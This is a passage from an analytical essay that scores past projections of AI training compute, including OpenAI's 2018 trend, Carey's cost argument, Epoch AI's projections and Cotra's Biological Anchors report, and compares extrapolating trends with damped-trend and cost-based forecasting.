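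By that standard, the direction of the trends has held up better than their slopes. METR's original seven-month doubling time was badly wrong within two years, though AI did keep improving. A forecaster who gets the slope right also has to translate it into abilities. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, the ECI would rise by 70 points in five years, nearly three times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. No existing model scores anywhere near that high, so even a forecaster who predicted the score correctly would have to guess what such a model could do.

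## How have earlier projections turned out, and which forecasting method do they favour?

Forecasters have been projecting AI training compute since at least 2018, so several of their five-year projections can now be checked. No projection has yet run a full ten years, though one is close.

### The 2018 trend, carried forward

In May 2018 OpenAI published an analysis of well-known AI systems from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, to AlphaGo Zero in late 2017. Training compute for the largest systems had grown 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months (about 11.5× a year).

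AlphaGo Zero took about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Nine more years of growth at the same rate would give 6 × 10³² FLOP in autumn 2026, about 600,000 times Bhatia's estimate of just under 10²⁷ for GPT-6 Astra. AlphaGo Zero was unusually large for its time, so a line through the middle of the data gives a more accurate projection. Lohn and Musser (2022) put the trendline at about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the end of 2021 in *AI and Compute*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Extending that line to autumn 2026 gives roughly 10³¹ FLOP, which is still about 10,000 times too high.

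OpenAI thought the trend could last "several more years" and made no nine-year projection. It warned that past trends were not enough to predict how long the growth would continue. But Greg Brockman, then its chief technology officer, told a US congressional committee that OpenAI expected five more years of the same growth on existing hardware. That growth implied 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by mid-2023 if projected from AlphaGo Zero, or 3 × 10²⁷ on the lower line. GPT-4, the largest model known at that point, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

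### The argument from cost

Two months after OpenAI's analysis, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, asked how long anyone could afford such growth. Compute for the largest experiments was rising tenfold about every year, but its price was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest experiment was therefore rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million. At that rate of growth, the largest experiment would cost $20 billion, roughly a year's research budget at Amazon or Google, in 3.5 to 4.5 years, and $200 billion, or 1 per cent of US output, in 5 to 6 years. Even if specialised chips made compute a thousand times cheaper, the trend would last only another 3 to 4 years. Carey concluded that it could last at most 3.5 to 10 years, depending on who was paying and how fast prices fell.

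Lohn and Musser repeated the exercise with newer data. At constant prices, a training run on the trendline would cost $450 million at the end of 2021 and more than the entire US GDP by June 2026. If the compute a dollar buys doubled every two years, the cost would pass GDP only 11 months later. They estimated that by the end of 2025 a single run would need every AI chip in every cloud data centre for three years. They expected the trend to break within two or three years and suspected it already had, because GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute that the trendline predicted.

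These dates depend so little on the inputs because the trend was so steep. At 11.5× a year, misjudging a limit by a factor of ten shifts the date by less than a year. Epoch AI now estimates that training costs are growing 3.5× a year, a rate at which the same mistake shifts the date by almost two years. An argument that costs will end today's trend therefore gives a less precise date.

Carey was right that growth at the 2018 rate could not last, and so were Lohn and Musser. But the slowdown came between 2018 and 2020, years before the money could have run out. GPT-3 probably cost about $5 million to train, and no known run has cost $20 billion. At the rental price used earlier, a run the size of Astra's costs about $1.4 billion. The cost argument gave a latest possible date for the end of the trend, and a forecaster who treated it as the expected date would have overestimated compute growth.

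Some of the limits assumed in earlier projections also rose. Carey assumed a private company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, because the largest research budgets were about that size. According to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure by the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in 2023. That figure covers all of the company's computing, not a single run, but it shows that the budgets of 2018 were a poor guide to what AI companies would later spend.

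Lohn and Musser were less accurate about what would come next. They expected progress to depend more on better algorithms and specialised applications, and less on larger training runs. They called data traffic between chips arguably the main obstacle to larger models, and noted that some experts doubted that developers could train a model like GPT-3 on many more chips. Training Grok 4 later took about 1,700 times as much compute as training GPT-3. Growth in training compute had slowed to about 5× a year and then stayed at that rate.

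Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, concluded instead from OpenAI's data that progress should soon slow, leaving AI at a disappointing level. If compute had been growing faster than people realised, each unit of it had achieved less than they thought, and the growth would end sooner. Garfinkel pointed out that people in other fields see fast-growing research spending as a bad sign. Drug companies, for example, worry that their costs have grown exponentially while their output has stayed flat.

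AI progress did not slow even though compute growth did. *On AI and Compute*, a forum post from March 2019, had already questioned part of the argument by treating capability as compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Anyone who learned that compute was higher than they expected should then lower their estimate of the algorithms, unless they had also underestimated capability, which was hard to measure. Either way, this reasoning covers only how good the algorithms were in 2018 and not how fast they would improve, which turned out to matter more.

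### Forecasts that allowed for slower growth

Carey also calculated when compute would pass certain milestones, such as the amount needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years. That is about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP on the median estimate of the brain's computing power. On OpenAI's trend, the largest training run would have passed it by early 2022. In fact, Grok 4 came close in 2025, and Astra is the first model with a public estimate above it.

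*On AI and Compute* preferred a lower figure for the brain, which put the milestone at about 10²⁵ FLOP. It forecast a project of that size within five years even if growth slowed. GPT-4 arrived four years later and was the first model above 10²⁵, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. The forecast was correct but easy to meet, since growth of less than 2× a year from AlphaGo Zero would have been enough.

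In 2022 Epoch AI published a projection that assumed growth in training compute would gradually slow from its average for notable models since 2010, a doubling every six months, towards the rate of Moore's law. It estimated when the slowdown would come by redoing Carey's cost argument with newer numbers. It gave a 75 per cent weight to a scenario in which fast growth could last about 8 more years, 20 per cent to one with 12 years and 5 per cent to one with 18. Ten thousand simulated paths gave a median of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest model of 2025, with a range from 2 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶.

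Epoch AI now estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, six times the projection's median and well above its range. If the projection was for the start of 2025, allowing for growth until Grok 4's release in July reduces the miss to about threefold. Estimates for individual models can also be off by more than that, so the projection may have been more accurate than it looks. The range was still too narrow, because it covered uncertainty about the growth rates and the date of the slowdown but not the year-to-year shocks in Farmer and Lafond's formula. With the illustrative volatility used earlier, that formula gives a standard error of about 0.6 orders of magnitude over three years, so a sixfold miss is unremarkable.

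| Projection | Assumed growth | Horizon | Projected (FLOP) | Actual, estimated (FLOP) | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's trend, from AlphaGo Zero | 11.5× a year | 9 years, to 2026 | 6 × 10³² | 10²⁷ | 600,000× too high |
| OpenAI's trend, Lohn and Musser's line | 11.5× a year | about 5 years, to 2026 | 10³¹ | 10²⁷ | 10,000× too high |
| Brockman, from AlphaGo Zero | 11.5× a year | 5 years, to 2023 | 2 × 10²⁹ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 8,000× too high |
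| *On AI and Compute* | slower than the trend | within 5 years, by 2024 | 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ in 2023 | none |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 4× a year, slowing | 3 years, to 2025 | 8 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 6× too low |

It is too early to judge Epoch AI's projection for 2030. The median is 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and training compute would have to grow about 2.8× a year from Astra's level to reach that by mid-2030. The range runs from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which Grok 4 has already matched, to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI described these figures as projections of past trends, not its best guess about the future.

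### Cotra's forecast of 2020

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors* used compute to forecast when AI would match people. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system using several reference points, or anchors, including the computation a human brain performs and all the computation in animal brains over evolution. Cotra then projected spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress to find when a developer could afford that much compute. The median date fell in the 2050s.

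Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast in 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, drawing on a report card by John Crox that used Epoch AI's data. Cotra was close on spending and chip prices, so she more or less predicted the data-centre boom, but she didn't account for training runs getting longer. Her largest error by far was in algorithmic progress, which she put at about 1.3× a year, compared with 3× in Epoch AI's data. Overall, she expected effective compute to grow 3.6× a year, and it grew 10.7×.

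Dividing 3.6 by 1.3 leaves growth of about 2.8× a year for compute itself, compared with 3.6× in the data Crox used. Over five years, the error in compute compounds to less than 4×, while the error in algorithms compounds to 65×.

Cotra had relied mainly on one paper, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet at recognising images fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. She assumed even slower progress for advanced AI, because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at an ability that no model has yet. Alexander reports that later research found faster progress on hard tasks, and that AlexNet's level had become an easy target with few gains left to find. Lohn and Musser used a similar figure, a 25-fold gain in six years, when they concluded that better algorithms could not make up for slower growth in compute.

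Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. The blogger Nostalgebraist cited the warning in an early critique, arguing that an elaborate model can depend on one or two rough guesses. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that the model was overconfident because it used single values for key inputs instead of ranges. The model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as those forecasters now commonly name.

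Alexander's verdict has two weaknesses. First, researchers still disagree about the rate of algorithmic progress. Patel and Han's experiments with small models imply less than 2× a year, which would make Cotra's guess only somewhat low, while Ho and colleagues estimate 6×, which would make it far too low. Second, the final date can't yet be compared with an outcome. Alexander notes that a later version of the model gives 2030 once Crox corrects the inputs, and that this matches current expectations, but such a match is weaker evidence than one with actual events.

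Still, the report has held up better than its headline date. Because Cotra forecast each input separately, critics could find the one that was wrong, replace it and keep the rest. They could not make the same kind of correction to a line fitted to past capability.

### How few ten-year forecasts anyone can score

Evidence from other fields might show whether forecasts this far ahead tend to be accurate. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for such evidence on behalf of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and found very little. Many old forecasts are too vague to judge, such as one from 1964 that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Others are precise, but the data needed to check them either conflict or no longer exist. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and few studies compared their forecasts with a simple baseline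 such as extending the trend.

Some precise forecasts were fairly accurate. A 1980 forecast predicted a world population of 6.35 billion in 2000, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. A 1972 forecast predicted 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere in 2000, and the actual level was about 370. But Muehlhauser warns against this kind of evidence, because anyone can pick a few successes or failures to suit their argument.

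The psychologist Philip Tetlock's studies of expert judgement avoid most of these problems, but they provide little evidence about ten-year forecasts. Tetlock asked experts about events up to 25 years ahead, but only a few of the ten-year questions had come due when he published his results in 2005. His "long-term" results mostly cover three to five years. Muehlhauser found that accuracy at five years had fallen towards chance, but by less than people often suggest when they cite these results as proof that experts do no better than chance. Many of the questions were also about politics, such as which party would hold a majority two elections later, and a trend in computing may be easier to predict.

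Compute projections do well by Muehlhauser's standards because they specify a quantity and a date, and a constant growth rate provides an obvious baseline. However, Muehlhauser notes that a reliable measure may disappear before a forecast comes due, and this has begun to happen as companies stop publishing their training compute. A forecast for 2036 may be impossible to score unless developers disclose more.

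### Letting the trend fade

Statisticians have a simple method for cases where a trend is real but may not last. Everette Gardner and Ed McKenzie proposed it in 1985. A damped trend starts at the current growth rate and shrinks it by a constant proportion each period:

*y*ₜ₊ₕ = *y*ₜ + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ) × *b*

Here *y* is the logarithm of compute, *b* is current growth in orders of magnitude a year, *h* is the number of years ahead, and φ is the damping factor. Setting φ to 1 extends the trend unchanged, while setting it to 0.9 shrinks growth in orders of magnitude by a tenth every year.

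In the M competitions, which test forecasting methods on large collections of mostly business and economic data, damped trends have generally beaten undamped ones, and by wider margins at longer horizons. With an undamped trend, any error in the growth rate produces a larger forecast error the further ahead the forecast goes, and damping limits this. The competitions are only a rough guide to AI, because few business series grow anything like 5× a year and the forecast horizons can be short. M3, for example, went no more than six years ahead with yearly data.

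The compute record allows two small tests. The first projects compute forward nine years, from AlphaGo Zero to Astra, at OpenAI's growth rate. The second projects it forward five years, from GPT-3 to Grok 4, at 6.9× a year, the growth rate of the largest models up to June 2020.

| Damping factor | AlphaGo Zero to Astra, nine years | GPT-3 to Grok 4, five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no damping) | 600,000× too high | 9× too high |
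| 0.9 | 120× too high | 1.4× too low |
| 0.8 | 1.3× too low | 9× too low |

Moderate damping would have improved both forecasts, the first enormously. But the best damping factor differs between the two, and a forecaster could not have known either value in advance. Both tests also begin just after a burst of unusually fast growth, which is when damping helps most. Epoch AI's 2022 projection, which also assumed that growth would slow, was too low.

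The next table applies damping to the current trend, starting from 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 with growth of 5× a year.

| Damping factor | Orders added in five years | Largest run in 2031 (FLOP) | Orders added in ten years | Largest run in 2036 (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no damping) | 3.5 | 3 × 10³⁰ | 7.0 | 10³⁴ |
| 0.95 | 3.0 | 10³⁰ | 5.3 | 2 × 10³² |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 4 × 10²⁹ | 4.1 | 10³¹ |
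| 0.8 | 1.9 | 8 × 10²⁸ | 2.5 | 3 × 10²⁹ |

With a damping factor of 0.9, growth falls to 2.6× a year by 2031 and about 1.8× by 2036. The projected runs lie between the two slower supply paths described earlier, one limited by the world's stock of chips and the other by budgets. That agreement is mildly reassuring because damping uses no information about chips or money. Choosing 0.9 instead of no damping lowers the forecast about eightfold at five years and about 800-fold at ten, and the past record is too short to show which factor is right.

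### Extending the line or modelling its causes

Some forecasters think that people who study the causes of a trend are too quick to predict its end. The causes they can name are only part of what drives it. Broader forces, such as commercial incentives, also push people to find a new method whenever an old one stops working. People can often see an obstacle before anyone has invented a way around it, so a list of known causes makes the trend look more likely to end than it is. This would also explain why people who simply extrapolated the trend have often been right, even when they gave the wrong reasons for it.

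Nearly everyone agrees that a past trend deserves some weight in a forecast, but they disagree about how much it deserves compared with knowledge of the causes. An economist in 2009 who extended Spain's past growth for another ten years, for example, would have missed a long slump. Each side can keep producing examples until there is a fair test, on trends chosen in advance, of how often extrapolation works and for which trends.

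The compute forecasts favour extrapolating the trend when the obstacle is technical, and reasoning from limits when it is economic. Lohn and Musser worried about traffic between chips, but this was an engineering problem, and engineers found ways around it. The cost argument rested on arithmetic, since nobody, however inventive, can spend more on a training run than the world produces. A forecaster who ignored this in 2018 would have been wrong by four to six orders of magnitude. Forecasters can reasonably expect unforeseen solutions to technical problems, but not one that lets spending outgrow the economy for long.

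There is a similar dispute about the timelines model of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts when AI will automate programming and then AI research. The model allows for slower growth in compute investment and for the possibility that doublings of the time horizon get easier. Critics object that extending a straight-line trend over time would predict better until something drastic happens. They point to computer chips, where progress followed the date slightly more closely than it followed the industry's cumulative investment. A 1990 forecast of Moore's law based on investment would probably have been less accurate than one that extended the straight line.

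But if a collapse in investment would end the trend, a moderate fall should slow it. We can't test this with the chip data, because investment grew fairly steadily for most of the period, so its effect is hard to separate from the passage of time. Investment might have been a better predictor than the date after about 2010, when the original form of Moore's law faltered, though perhaps only because spending fell in response. Chips may also be a poor comparison, because manufacturers get better at making them through practice, whereas a model's time horizon depends more directly on the resources that go into it.

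Other critics think the model relies too heavily on the past trend continuing. They suspect that the recent acceleration is temporary, since AI developers cannot keep expanding reinforcement learning so quickly. One of the model's developers answered that he had already estimated the current doubling time at 5.5 months, slower than the recent trend. By November 2026 the measured doubling time was 3.6 months, so growth has so far been faster than he estimated.

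The record of compute forecasts favours a compromise between the two methods. Extending the recent growth rate is a sensible starting point for the first few years, and would have worked well from 2020. Beyond that, the forecast should assume that growth slows towards a rate that budgets and chip production can support, with a range wide enough to include growth continuing at the recent rate. Forecasting capability also requires a separate forecast of algorithmic progress, since Cotra's compute inputs were nearly right, yet many forecasters think her date for transformative AI is decades too late.

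Informed forecasters still disagree widely about when artificial general intelligence will arrive. Alexander's review in Astral Codex Ten gives a range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, with later dates held only by people who expect the current approach to fail. Moss's straight-line fit to METR's data has AI completing tasks that would take a person 125 years by 2032, which is towards the early end of that range.

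Moss's date and a much later date for general intelligence can both be right, because AI could succeed at software tasks long before it can do every office job. A forecaster may accept the trend in compute and benchmarks but doubt that it applies to all office work.
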